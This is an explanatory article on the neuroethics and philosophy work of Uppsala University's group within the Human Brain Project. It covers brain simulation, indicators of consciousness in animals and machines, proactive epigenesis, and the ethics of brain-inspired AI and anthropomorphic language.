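# Uppsala University's Neuroethics and Philosophy Work in the Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023

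## The Human Brain Project and the Uppsala group's approach to neuroethics

The Human Brain Project (HBP) was a European Union research programme in which neuroscientists and computer scientists worked to model the human brain. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and left behind EBRAINS, a digital infrastructure for brain research. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports that more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries took part. They included philosophers from the start, based mainly at the Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics (CRB) at Uppsala University in Sweden, where the philosopher Kathinka Evers led the work. Their field was neuroethics, which deals with the ethical, legal and social questions that brain research raises. The Uppsala group also asked the more theoretical question of what brain science can tell us about consciousness, identity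 and morality.

### What the project set out to do

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the HBP as one of two "flagships", very large research programmes that it hoped would strengthen European industry. The other studied graphene. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, researchers around the world were to work together to explain how the brain functions and what goes wrong in brain disease, and eventually to build computers that could match the brain's abilities. The HBP planned six computing platforms, covering neuroinformatics, medical informatics, high-performance computing, brain simulation, neuromorphic computing and neurorobotics.

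Brain simulation means running a computer model of a brain, or part of one, at a chosen level of biological detail. Neuromorphic computing uses hardware whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, often to save energy or time. In brain-inspired AI, designers deliberately constrain the structure or operation of an artificial intelligence system using what they know of biological brains. Such a system can run on neuromorphic or ordinary chips.

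The project's founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists thought this far-fetched, and it did not happen. As Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) recounts, the HBP produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and personalised brain models for planning epilepsy surgery. It also produced a map of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a whole human brain.

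The HBP also received less than the €1 billion the Commission had promised. Its funding came to €607 million, of which the EU provided €406 million. After a ramp-up phase that ended in March 2016, the core project had €89 million for the two years to March 2018 (Human Brain Project, presentation, 2017) and €88 million for the next two (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase*, 2018). For the final phase, from April 2020, the Commission granted €150 million, and the HBP narrowed its research to brain networks, their role in consciousness, and artificial neural networks (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *Human Brain Project announces new phase*, 2020).

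In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the cognitive neuroscience from the project, and neuroscientists protested in an open letter to the Commission. Scientific American reported more than 150 signatures, while Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project as it enters the final phase* reported more than 800. Independent specialists then advised the HBP to state its goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back. In February 2015 the HBP's board of directors voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger board.

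### The Ethics and Society subproject

The HBP began with thirteen subprojects, including Ethics and Society (SP12), which covered ethics, philosophy, foresight and public engagement. In their preface to a bibliography of this work by the Human Brain Project (2023), Evers and Lise Bitsch of the Danish Board of Technology put the share of social science and humanities at about 5% of the budget. Uppsala University's press release *Ethical challenges of human brain simulation* (2013) also gives a figure of 5%, but as a share of the project's researchers. If the budget share applied to the EU's contribution, it came to roughly €20 million over ten years, a large sum for this kind of research.

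At the launch, Evers directed the division with Jean-Pierre Changeux, a neurobiologist at the Institut Pasteur and the Collège de France in Paris. Later pages, including the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *The Human Brain Project*, list only Evers as director. SP12 lasted until the HBP reorganised in 2020, and Bitsch led the work package on responsible research in the final phase.

Five institutions carried most of the work:

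- Uppsala did the philosophy and neuroethics.
- King's College London did foresight. Its social scientists built scenarios of where HBP research might lead, so that directors and researchers could see ethical and social concerns early.
- The Danish Board of Technology, which specialises in public consultation, ran the engagement with citizens and other outside groups.
- De Montfort University in Leicester ran ethics support, which included procedures for handling ethical issues and checks that researchers complied with laws and ethical codes.
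- The Institut Pasteur contributed mainly through Changeux, whose theory of how experience shapes the brain became a foundation of the Uppsala group's thinking.

The Uppsala researchers came to the project with different backgrounds. Evers had written a doctoral thesis on indeterminacy in logic, philosophy and physics before turning to the philosophy of mind. She told the interviewer Richard Marshall that she could not see how anyone would understand the mind while "ignoring the organ that does the job". Michele Farisco works on consciousness, particularly how to recognise it in patients who cannot respond, in animals and in machines. Arleen Salles, who also held a post at a philosophical research centre in Buenos Aires, wrote on human identity and how people describe AI in human terms. Manuel Guerrero, a sociologist with training in bioethics, studied human rights and the "dual use" of brain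 research, meaning its possible military or other harmful applications.

Guerrero also worked in both philosophy and ethics support. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, proposed supplementing the usual ethics committee review with continuing dialogue between researchers and ethicists.

### Fundamental neuroethics

Evers divides neuroethics into applied and fundamental work. Applied neuroethics covers practical questions, such as whether healthy people should take drugs to improve their memory, or who may see a brain scan. Fundamental neuroethics concerns whether knowledge of the brain is relevant to consciousness, personal identity and moral judgement and, if so, how it can deepen our understanding of them. Evers thinks that the applied work needs this foundation and that the field had neglected the fundamental questions.

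The group's main tool is conceptual analysis, which means working out what a term such as "consciousness" covers, what a theory assumes when it uses the term, and what follows if the term changes. *Neuroethics & neurophilosophy*, from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, describes this "conceptual neuroethics" alongside two other approaches. "Neurobioethics" applies ethical theory to practical problems, while "empirical neuroethics" uses brain data to inform questions such as what moral reasoning is.

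A case that Evers mentions shows why ethics needs conceptual analysis. It is the claim that doctors can "communicate" through a brain scanner with patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. The scanner shows a pattern of activity. To conclude that a patient has answered, one must decide what counts as an answer and whether giving one requires awareness. To conclude that the doctors should then do as the patient asks, one must also decide which mental capacities give a person's wishes authority. Neither more scans nor philosophy alone can settle these questions. Evers adapts a line of Kant's to argue that analysis of the mind without empirical content is empty, and empirical study of it without conceptual analysis is blind.

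The method is based on a view of the brain that Evers calls informed materialism. On this view, every mental process rests on physical and chemical mechanisms, so there is no separate soul. But the brain is also active without outside stimulation, projects its own expectations onto the world, and has emotions and values built into how it works, so it is more than an input-output machine. An adequate account of experience must therefore draw on people's reports about themselves as well as physical measurements. Evers acknowledges that history has made people wary of biological accounts of morality. Political movements have used genetics to justify existing privilege, and behaviourist psychologists tried to do without the mind altogether for much of the twentieth century.

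### Why responsible research needs philosophy

The official framework for the HBP's ethics work was Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), which the European Commission promoted across its research funding. Under RRI, researchers, funders and the public share responsibility and examine the aims, process and likely effects of research while it is under way. Traditional research ethics concentrates on whether scientists follow the rules and leaves the effects of their findings to policymakers. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) explains that the HBP used a version of RRI that a British research council had set out under the acronym AREA, for anticipation, reflection, engagement and action.

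The "reflection" part is the vaguest, and it is where the Uppsala group saw its own role. In *Neuroethics and Philosophy in Responsible Research and Innovation* (2018, printed in the 2019 volume of the journal *Neuroethics*), Salles, Evers and Farisco note that writers on RRI mostly took reflection to mean that scientists should examine their own motives, commitments and social assumptions. They agree that scientists should do this, that social scientists can help, and that public consultation can bring in values that scientists overlook. But they argue that the concepts behind the research need examining too, because these shape which questions scientists ask and which interpretations of the results are legitimate. If philosophers are brought in only afterwards, to supply ethical principles for managing the risks, the most important choices have already been made.

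The paper's discussion of poverty is the best example of this. Neuroscientists have found that growing up poor is associated with differences in how children's brains develop, including in the systems that regulate thought, emotion and stress. These differences can be interpreted as a deficit or as an adaptation to hard circumstances. The measurements may be the same either way, but the choice of word matters a good deal for policy and for how people see the poor. Salles and colleagues note that people in North and South America often explain poverty as a personal failure, while social explanations dominate in Western and Northern Europe. A public consultation would not settle the question, because it would collect these attitudes without showing whether the brain data support either of them.

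Their example from consciousness research is more contentious. Farisco and colleagues had proposed an "intrinsic consciousness theory", according to which the brain constantly models and evaluates the world, and this spontaneous activity is itself consciousness at a very basic level, even when the person is unaware of it. On this view, what we usually call the unconscious is an unaware form of consciousness. Salles and colleagues conclude that medicine should stop reserving research and resources for brain-injured patients who show signs of awareness, because others may retain abilities and needs that matter ethically.

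This shows how much can depend on the definition of consciousness, and why relying on one is risky. Most people care about consciousness because they care about what a patient feels or knows. If a theory extends the word to states the patient is unaware of, it doesn't follow that the same moral concern applies to those states. Salles and colleagues are careful to say only that such states "might be ethically relevant". The argument for better care would be stronger if it rested on the abilities these patients retain, whatever we call them.

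The paper makes a persuasive but incomplete case for including philosophers in RRI. Salles and colleagues deliberately set aside the limitations of RRI, and they draw their examples largely from the group's own research. They show that conceptual choices have consequences, but don't describe an HBP experiment or funding decision that turned out differently because a philosopher had examined its concepts.

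### An example: proactive epigenesis

*Proactive epigenesis and ethical innovation* (Evers and Changeux, 2016), published in *EMBO Reports*, presents the group's most ambitious attempt to connect brain science with ethics. It builds on a theory that Changeux had developed decades earlier. During development, the brain forms a large number of synapses, the connections between neurons. Activity in the network then strengthens and stabilises some of them, while others disappear. Genes limit this process but do not fix its result.

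Changeux calls the process epigenesis by selective stabilisation of synapses. It differs from the chemical changes to the packaging of DNA that biologists often mean by "epigenetic". Some of the activity arises inside the brain and begins before birth. After birth, much of it comes from the surroundings. In *Can We Be Epigenetically Proactive?* (2015), a longer statement of the argument, Evers writes that the organisation of the adult brain takes about fifteen years to develop, and that a child's culture leaves physical traces in the brain throughout that time. Learning a language is one example. Evers and Changeux think that learning right from wrong is another, because children internalise the ethical rules of their society as the brain selects among its networks. Evers suggests that such rules take the form of acquired patterns of connections, perhaps stored in the frontal cortex, which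 guide decisions from the top down.

According to Evers, this process has to work with humans who are disposed from birth to self-interest, to wanting control and to pushing away whatever they find painful. Evers also calls humans "empathetic xenophobes". Empathy, in Evers's usage, is the ability to grasp what others feel, and sympathy is caring about it. We understand that a hungry child in a distant country suffers as a child next door would, yet we care far less. This was perhaps tolerable when people could affect only those near them, but our actions now change the climate and the prospects of future generations, and our sympathies have not grown to match.

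Societies already shape children's brains, mostly without thinking about it in those terms. Evers and Changeux suggest doing so "proactively", by developing new ethical rules and forms of education that take account of how the brain develops. This would work through upbringing, schools and social institutions, and need not involve surgery or drugs.

Salles and colleagues later applied similar reasoning to young offenders. Studies that measured the brain's magnetic fields found that the synchrony of neural activity rises through childhood, drops in late adolescence along with performance on cognitive tasks, and then reorganises. Salles and colleagues argue that if adolescence is a "neurodevelopmental crisis", society should respond with special care, such as suitable education and physical exercise, and punishing minors as adults may breach their human rights. In *Drug Addiction* (2018), Farisco,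 Evers and Changeux extended the theory to addiction. They argue that because people absorb the rules of their surroundings largely unconsciously, responsibility for addiction has to be considered together with the social conditions in which it develops.

Some steps in this argument are better supported than others. It is well established that experience prunes and strengthens synapses. The claim that ethical rules exist in the brain as particular stabilised networks is a hypothesis, and Evers and Changeux call it one in their subtitle. The practical step is weaker still. Any upbringing that works must change the brain somehow, so the theory gives a reason to think that moral education can succeed, and perhaps that it should start early. But it does not identify which lessons would widen a child's sympathies, and an upbringing full of hatred would stabilise synapses just as well.

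The proposal therefore depends on who chooses the values and on what grounds. Salles, a member of the group, raised this point in a short comment, *Proactive Epigenesis and Ethics* (2017). She explained the proposal sympathetically but objected that Evers and Changeux made moral claims without the justification or ethical framework such claims need, and she asked them to develop the moral side of their view. In a response in the same journal, Evers and Changeux called the criticism pertinent and useful, and agreed that they should define their core concepts more clearly and that normative claims must be justified.

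A society that sets out to shape its children's moral dispositions needs to decide which dispositions are good and how far it may go before it interferes with their freedom to reach their own views. Neuroscience can inform these decisions, for instance by showing when children are most open to influence, but it cannot provide the standard for judging the result.

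## Brain simulation and the possibility of machine consciousness

The HBP set out to simulate the human brain, which raised two questions of the kind the Uppsala group works on: what would count as a simulation of a brain, and whether a good enough one could be conscious.

### What it means to simulate a brain

Dudai and Evers took up both questions a year into the project, in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014). Yadin Dudai, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, also worked in the HBP. Dudai and Evers point out that "simulation" is an umbrella term whose meaning and goals differ between disciplines. In neuroscience the broad goal is to understand the brain, so it matters what counts as understanding. According to Uppsala University's press release on the paper, *Brain simulation raises questions*, many scientists think they understand a system when they have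 a mental model that lets them predict how it would behave under different conditions. Brain scientists can do this only for a limited number of basic functions.

Scientists could simulate a brain function without understanding it. A team could copy enough detail into a computer for the model to behave like real brain tissue, and still not know which details produce the behaviour. The team would then have to explain both the model and the tissue. Dudai and Evers raise this worry when they ask whether scientists can truly understand what they are about to build.

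They also ask whether anyone can simulate a brain apart from its body. If experience selects among the brain's connections, as Evers and Changeux hold, an adult brain is the product of a particular life, lived in a body and among other people. Pär Segerdahl, who edits the Uppsala centre's blog, reports that Evers therefore thinks scientists must simulate an "experienced brain", together with the surroundings that keep changing it. Evers called this "a daunting task". The requirement seems right for a whole human brain, but more limited simulations, such as a model of how one type of neuron fires, don't need to meet it.

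Dudai and Evers were cautious about the HBP's prospects because scientists knew too little, the data were hard to collect, and computers were not powerful enough. Segerdahl expected the project to produce simulations of more limited functions, often in the mouse brain.

Dudai and Evers argue that a computer can never be conscious if consciousness results from the way biological matter in particular is organised or functions, but that it might be if organisation alone is enough, whatever the material. They didn't say which is true, and much of the group's later work tries to make progress on the question.

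### Simulating consciousness to help patients

Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for a medical use. Jeanette Hellgren Kotaleski holds posts at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. The paper takes over a ranking of simulations from a 2010 survey by de Garis and colleagues, which runs from the most biologically faithful to the least:

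1. Models that engineers can connect to a living brain or body, where they might take over the role of the part they simulate.
2. Detailed models of one brain subsystem that reproduce its internal dynamics and the way it turns inputs into outputs.
3. Models that match a subsystem's dynamics numerically without reproducing its function precisely.
4. High-level models of a subsystem or the whole brain that skip details and aim at some overall properties.
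5. Large neural models that demonstrate what the hardware can run, with no claim to match data from real brains.

We therefore learn little from the number of neurons in a simulation alone, because a model of the fifth kind can be very large and still add nothing to our understanding of the brain.

Modellers can also work top-down, choosing a behaviour or property of the whole brain and putting in elements that produce it, or bottom-up, modelling the components and seeing what emerges when they interact. The HBP worked bottom-up, modelling the parts of a phenomenon at one scale and combining them to find out what happens at the next. This breaks a hard problem into manageable pieces, but most components of the brain change their properties as they interact, so modellers cannot simply add them up. Farisco and colleagues recommend a hybrid, in which researchers would start from a theoretical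 description of, say, consciously seeing something, divide it into sub-processes, and check which of these they can simulate with existing models of particular brain structures.

The patients in question have disorders of consciousness, which are conditions after brain injury, such as coma or the minimally conscious state, in which awareness is absent, reduced or hard to detect. Doctors cannot rely on what these patients say or do, so they look for neural correlates of consciousness, the brain structures and activity that accompany conscious states. A computer model of these correlates would have some advantages over a brain scan. Researchers could measure everything in it, change any parameter and repeat an experiment as often as they liked. They could also try out several drugs and forecast how a disorder will develop without putting a vulnerable person through more tests.

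But Farisco and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between brain activity and experience does not explain how the two are related. It is compatible with several accounts, including a non-physical mind that interacts with the brain. The correlates are also an imperfect guide in practice. One patient whom doctors had diagnosed as unresponsive showed activity in certain cortical areas similar to that of healthy people, while many patients whose behaviour indicated that they were conscious did not show it on the same test. Researchers also disagree about which activity matters, so a modeller would have to choose between competing views. The paper cites evidence that awareness requires a wide network across the frontal and parietal lobes, but also an increasingly accepted view that the correlates lie towards the back of the brain and that frontal activity reflects attention and reporting.

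A further problem depends on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as how pain feels. A simulation might show how information spreads through the brain until a patient could report it. But even a perfect simulation of a brain in pain would reproduce only the brain's activity, and a doctor would need some other reason to conclude that the patient feels anything.

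Medicine may not need a model that explains experience. A model that forecasts who will recover is useful even if it doesn't, and doctors can check its forecasts against what happens. Using a model to judge whether a patient is aware today is harder, because researchers could validate it only on patients whose awareness they had already established by other means.

Farisco and colleagues also think that, because brains vary so much, a simulation would represent a typical brain, and doctors would have to infer the properties of a real one from it. A severely injured brain is far from typical. The HBP's personalised models for epilepsy surgery suggest that modellers can fit a simulation to one person for some purposes, but the 2018 paper is a proposal and doesn't simulate any patient.

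### Six indicators of consciousness

Nobody can observe another being's experience directly, so the difficulty with unresponsive patients also arises with animals and machines. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, proposed six signs to look for. Cyriel Pennartz is a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam. The paper starts from the view that consciousness has a biological function: it gives a subject a unified survey of its body and surroundings, drawn from several senses. The survey is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory inputs. Reflexes and habits work without it, but it helps with complex decisions. Pennartz and colleagues derive the six indicators from this view, mostly with animals in mind, and they apply to machines with varying ease:

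- Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning. If a rat presses a lever for food, and soon stops once it has eaten its fill of that food, it was acting for the outcome and not out of habit. A robot that opens doors may also have a goal in its software, so a machine can meet this indicator cheaply.
- Brain anatomy and physiology. In mammals, consciousness depends on the cortex and its connections with the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Birds have comparable structures. A machine has neither, so one would have to look for parts that do the same job.
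- Accurate perception combined with judgements about it. Monkeys with damage to the visual cortex could locate a stimulus better than chance while indicating, with a key, that they had not seen it. Engineers could program a robot to give "seen" and "unseen" responses.
- Episodic memory. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. Pennartz and colleagues thought that it would take substantial work to give a robot such a memory and have it show in behaviour.
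- Susceptibility to illusions. Mice respond to contours that are not there, which suggests that their brains interpret what they receive. A machine would need to misperceive in a similar way, which would also take work.
- Visuospatial behaviour. A monkey called Helen, who had lost nearly all of her primary visual cortex, kept trying to pick up the same piece of black tape from the floor, as if it were new each time. A robot would have to treat objects as staying in place while it moved around them.

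None of these indicators proves that a creature is conscious. Pennartz and colleagues want to combine them into a graded judgement, as doctors do when they add up scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, and they give most weight to agreement between the indicators. Rodents and birds do well on all six, though the evidence is incomplete. *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, a 2022 paper on the care of unresponsive patients, applied the same list to people with brain injuries. It uses the word "indicator" because "criterion" may suggest a clear threshold.

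In 2019 Pennartz and colleagues judged that no robot or neural network was conscious. One reason was that networks which usually labelled pictures correctly still made gross mistakes about what was happening in them. This reason is weaker now that AI systems are much better at interpreting scenes. Another reason was that leading image-recognition networks passed information in only one direction, which left no place for an internal model of the world. That objection applies to a particular design, and Pennartz and colleagues mentioned others that looked more promising.

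Two of the objections that Pennartz and colleagues raise would apply even to a machine that met the behavioural indicators. Its designers may have programmed the behaviour in advance, as with the Honda robot that kicked a football into a goal in the same way at every show. Or the machine may be so fast that it can examine its surroundings item by item and never needs a unified survey of them. They therefore suggest observing machines over a long period in changing conditions, much as biologists study animals in the wild. They give the example of orcas that make waves together to wash their prey off the ice, which requires each orca to keep track of the others, the ice and the prey.

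This would expose a robot with a fixed routine. It would be less effective against a flexible but unconscious machine, which Pennartz and colleagues accept is possible. The indicators may be good evidence in animals partly because animals share an evolutionary history with us and have similar nervous systems. A machine that shows the same behaviour lacks that supporting evidence.

### The brain as a benchmark

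*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) focuses on the brain rather than behaviour, and finds several differences between AI and the human brain that may matter for consciousness. The paper appeared after the HBP had ended, and its acknowledgements list no funder.

Brains contain a great variety of proteins, neurotransmitters and cell types, and drugs that act on them can alter or remove consciousness. Computers, as Farisco and colleagues put it, "have no pharmacology". Brains also have many levels of organisation, from molecules to large networks, that influence one another in both directions. They have the spontaneous activity that Evers's informed materialism emphasises, and experience shapes their connections for about 25 years after birth. They also belong to bodies whose needs give events emotional value. An AI system can pursue a goal, but nothing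 suggests that it experiences anything when it reaches that goal.

Brains and computers also differ in speed. Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres per second, and a stimulus may take some 300 milliseconds to reach consciousness. Computers process information up to eight orders of magnitude faster. Farisco and colleagues suggest that consciousness may have evolved to help creatures with limited memory and processing power handle complex information. A machine without those limits might do the same tasks without consciousness. If so, better performance would not be a sign that AI is getting closer to being conscious.

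The paper also divides human consciousness into four stages of development:

| Stage | What it involves | Who reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Spontaneous movement, stored representations, exploring, approaching and avoiding | Rats and mice; roughly, a fetus at 25 to 30 weeks |
| Recursive consciousness | Holding several representations in mind, imitation, joint attention | Vervet monkeys; newborn babies |
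| Self-consciousness | Recognising oneself in a mirror, some basic language | Children at the end of their second year; to some extent, perhaps chimpanzees |
| Reflective consciousness | Understanding other minds, full experience that one can report | Children from about three to five years |

Farisco and colleagues think AI may reach the first stage, and possibly some features of the second. AI systems can keep information in working memory, integrate it across the whole system and make decisions. But they have little of the long interaction with a physical and social world through which, on this account, a self develops. The researchers conclude that machines do not appear able to reach the two higher stages at present.

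The scale fits machines badly. Children acquire these abilities in order, whereas a language model can talk fluently about itself and other people's beliefs without having explored a room or avoided a danger. What "minimal consciousness" would mean in a machine is also unclear. On the paper's account, a fetus at this stage would perceive pain, yet Farisco and colleagues also write that current AI may approximate access consciousness but appears unable to have phenomenal consciousness. A machine at the first stage might therefore have a mouse's abilities without its feelings, which most people would not call consciousness. The paper sensibly recommends not using the same general word for humans and machines for now.

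### Two rival views

Functionalists would question this comparison because they hold that a mental state depends on what a system does, so different materials could produce the same mind. Farisco and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others as an example of this view. The report derives indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checks AI systems for those indicators. On this approach, an AI system's lack of neurotransmitters matters only if neurotransmitters do something that a chip cannot.

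The disagreement is partly about how much detail "what a system does" includes. Farisco and colleagues draw on the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a complex, integrated function such as consciousness may constrain a system's physical structure down to fine details. If so, even a functionalist might need something very like a brain to produce consciousness. This makes the functionalist's task harder than it seemed, but it doesn't establish which details are essential.

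Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a different answer. It identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is the information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate. The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). A system in which signals only travel forward has a Φ of zero, so consciousness requires feedback loops, and these must exist physically. On this theory, a digital simulation of a brain can't be conscious, however well it behaves, because the computer running it doesn't have the brain's causal structure. A neuromorphic machine could be conscious if its physical parts acted on one another as neurons do. Dudai and Evers's second option, that organisation alone is enough, therefore covers both functionalists, who may accept the right organisation in software, and Tononi, who requires it in the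 hardware.

Pennartz and colleagues had already objected to this theory. Nobody can calculate Φ for a large system. The theory also appears to imply that weather systems are conscious to some degree, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that devices such as DVD players can integrate a great deal of information. A defender can reply that consciousness may be more widespread than we thought. Pennartz and colleagues answer that we could then never test the theory, since it would override every independent sign of whether something is conscious. This is a good objection, though it leaves open what should count as an independent sign in a machine.

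Farisco and colleagues use the brain as a benchmark for machine consciousness because it is the best place to find evidence. They don't claim that a conscious machine must copy the brain, and they accept that it might have a different form of consciousness. This makes their position easier to defend but limits what they can conclude. If none of the brain features they list as missing from AI is known to be necessary for consciousness, the absence of those features is only weak evidence that AI isn't conscious. The list is more useful to an engineer looking for ideas than to someone deciding how to treat an existing system.

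### Dimensions of consciousness

In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, Evers, Farisco and colleagues tried to move away from treating artificial consciousness as a yes-or-no question. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2024 and in *Physics of Life Reviews* in 2025. The European Commission funded the work through CAVAA, a project separate from the HBP. CAVAA aims to develop artificial awareness (Klingvall, *How to understand artificial consciousness on a conceptual level*, 2025).

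Evers and colleagues first warn against what they call the analytical fallacy. For example, someone might measure a high level of integrated information in a machine and conclude that the machine is conscious. The measurement is empirical, but the conclusion follows only if the theory linking integrated information to consciousness is true. Without independent support for that theory, the argument is circular.

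Their own model treats consciousness as having several components, such as wakefulness and awareness. Each component has its own dimensions, such as the richness of perception, the strength of good and bad feelings, the unity of experience, and the sense of self. A creature can be high on one dimension and low on another, and it may have some that humans lack, such as echolocation. Researchers can compare the resulting profiles without ranking one creature above another.

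Evers and colleagues test the model on awareness. At a minimum, they require that a system be able to select relevant information and that it use this information intentionally to achieve its goals. They then consider a robot that learns in two ways. One method models the long-term effects of the robot's actions, which is flexible but takes a lot of computing. The other relies on simpler learned responses. A controller switches between them to reduce computation. Evers and colleagues conclude that the robot selects information for its goals and so may have "an important dimension of awareness". But they do not think it acts intentionally, because its designers set those goals and it shows no sign of an inner drive.

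The example shows a weakness in the model, because the robot fails one of the two conditions for awareness and still gets credit for part of it. Later the paper suggests that a system with a level above zero on any dimension has some consciousness. Yet the dimensions it discusses include reasoning and learning, and it leaves open whether these are dimensions of consciousness or only of cognition. If they belong only to cognition, a program could score above zero and experience nothing. Evers and colleagues concede that their approach may not settle whether a machine has phenomenal consciousness. In a blog post on the paper, Farisco also leaves open whether there can be a "ghost in the machine". The model can still make claims about AI more precise, because researchers who use it must say which ability they mean.

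### Later replies and doubts

Farisco and Evers returned to phenomenal consciousness in a 2025 preprint, also part of their work for CAVAA. According to a summary in the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *Artificial consciousness*, their main concern is the "gaming problem". Developers train AI on human-produced material, so a system may show human signs of feeling simply because it has learned to reproduce them. The preprint compares five ways of looking for better evidence, which start from theories of consciousness, biological life, the human brain, other conscious animals, and lists of indicators. Farisco and Evers recommend combining them. This should help where it adds facts about a system's structure, which are harder to imitate than conversation. But all five draw mainly on what we know about living things, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent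 tests.

Evers has become more doubtful about the question itself. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews imagined a robot rat that copies a real rat's brain neuron for neuron and behaves identically. They argued that if certain signs show pain in the rat, it would be inconsistent to reject the same signs in the robot. Evers replied that the rat is alive and the robot is not, and that this could be the difference that matters. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues more directly that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

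In the same reply, Evers wrote that the idea of conscious AI has no more empirical support than the idea that volcanoes experience their eruptions. This goes too far, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper Evers wrote with Farisco and Changeux. In it, they credit AI with working memory, global integration and decision-making, and suggest that it may reach minimal consciousness. These abilities may not be enough for experience, but they give us a reason to ask whether AI is conscious, and volcanoes have none of them.

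Evers's most recent position is that we can neither affirm nor rule out artificial consciousness. According to Uppsala University's *Artificial consciousness* (2026), Evers also considers it "a monumentally dangerous idea" to develop conscious machines whose minds we might be unable to detect or understand. Because human sympathy is selective, a machine that shared human values would not necessarily be kind. This warning is in tension with some of the group's earlier work. The paper with Farisco and Changeux went beyond clarifying what machine consciousness would mean, which is compatible with opposing its development, and offered its list of brain features as a way to speed that development up.

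## The ethics of brain-inspired AI and neuromorphic computing

Most engineers who borrow ideas from the brain want AI that learns from fewer examples, adapts to new situations or uses less energy. They are not trying to make a conscious machine. The Uppsala group wrote about the ethics of this work from 2020 onwards, starting with the words researchers use for it.

### Human words for machines

Anthropomorphism means describing or thinking of something non-human as if it had human traits. Other scholars had already written a good deal about how the public does this, especially with social robots. *Anthropomorphism in AI* (Salles, Evers and Farisco, 2020) looks at how computer scientists, designers and programmers do it. AI researchers have described machines as learning, understanding and deciding since the field began. In a summary of the paper, Segerdahl points out that researchers in brain-inspired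 AI project human traits onto machines in a second way, by also talking about artificial neurons and synapses as if they had put brain tissue into the computer.

According to the paper, this language can hide how the technology differs from human intelligence. It can keep developers looking mainly to the brain for ideas when another design might work better, and make neuroscientists more likely to treat AI uncritically as a model of the brain. It also encourages hype, because a "neural network that learns" sounds like a small brain, even in an otherwise accurate press release.

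Salles and Farisco (2024), in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, accept a likeness between human learning and learning in artificial networks. Learning changes the connections between neurons in a person and the numerical weights between units in an artificial network. But they object that the word "learning" also suggests experience, flexibility and even wisdom, which they think hardly apply to systems so dependent on their training data.

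The warning is useful if people also guard against the opposite mistake. Someone determined to avoid human words may overlook an ability that a machine has. Researchers can test whether a system copes with unfamiliar problems, whatever they call its training.

### From concepts to ethical questions

In *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Farisco, Evers and Salles examined the word "intelligence" in the same way. In the life sciences it can mean solving problems through flexible and innovative behaviour, which helps an organism survive and doesn't require awareness. Many AI researchers also define intelligence as the flexible pursuit of goals, but an organism's goals, unlike an AI system's, come from its needs and emotions.

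The paper concludes from this that if doing a job ethically requires a quality that AI lacks, we should address that lack before AI replaces people in the job, however intelligent the AI is. Its main examples are the care of old people and young children. The paper found AI lacking in emotional involvement and in the ability to reach a less obvious explanation when the obvious one is wrong. For instance, a crying person may be joyful rather than in pain.

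The second of these is out of date, since current language models can easily suggest several reasons why someone might be crying. The argument from emotion has held up better, but it is incomplete. Farisco and colleagues value empathy largely because it directs a carer's attention to what someone needs, and this reason would no longer apply if a machine noticed those needs as reliably as a good nurse. Even then, a robot that acts out affection may still deceive the person it looks after, and small children may still need carers who really have emotions.

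In 2022 the same three philosophers proposed a procedure for AI ethics, which Farisco sets out in three steps:

1. Conceptual relevance: can we attribute a given notion, such as autonomy, to AI?
2. Ethical relevance: does that notion call for ethical evaluation?
3. Ethical value: what is its ethical significance, and what should we do about it?

Engineers call a warehouse robot autonomous if it works without anyone steering it. Moral philosophers usually use the word for the ability to choose one's goals for reasons, which the robot lacks. The first step is to distinguish these meanings, because someone who confuses them might blame the robot and excuse the company that installed it. The second is to evaluate the ethics of the robot's autonomy in the engineers' sense, since nobody may be watching when it makes a mistake. The last is to weigh that loss of supervision against benefits such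 as fewer injuries to workers.

However, the procedure can stop too early. If a chatbot doesn't care about its users, the notion of caring fails at the first step. Yet some users may believe it cares and act on that belief, which is an ethical problem in itself.

### What counts as brain-inspired

The group's main work on the subject is *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024). It appeared seven months after the HBP ended, but the project funded it and brought together its nine authors, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and specialists in neuromorphic hardware. They ask whether anything about brain-inspired AI is ethically unique.

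They define an AI system as brain-inspired when constraints taken from the brain make specific parts of the system biologically realistic. A designer might copy only one mechanism, such as how a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the exact timing of the signals on either side of it. Brains differ between species and individuals and have many levels of organisation, so the designer must choose which features to copy and at what level. A system can be realistic at one level but not another, because the same kind of neuron can carry out different computations.

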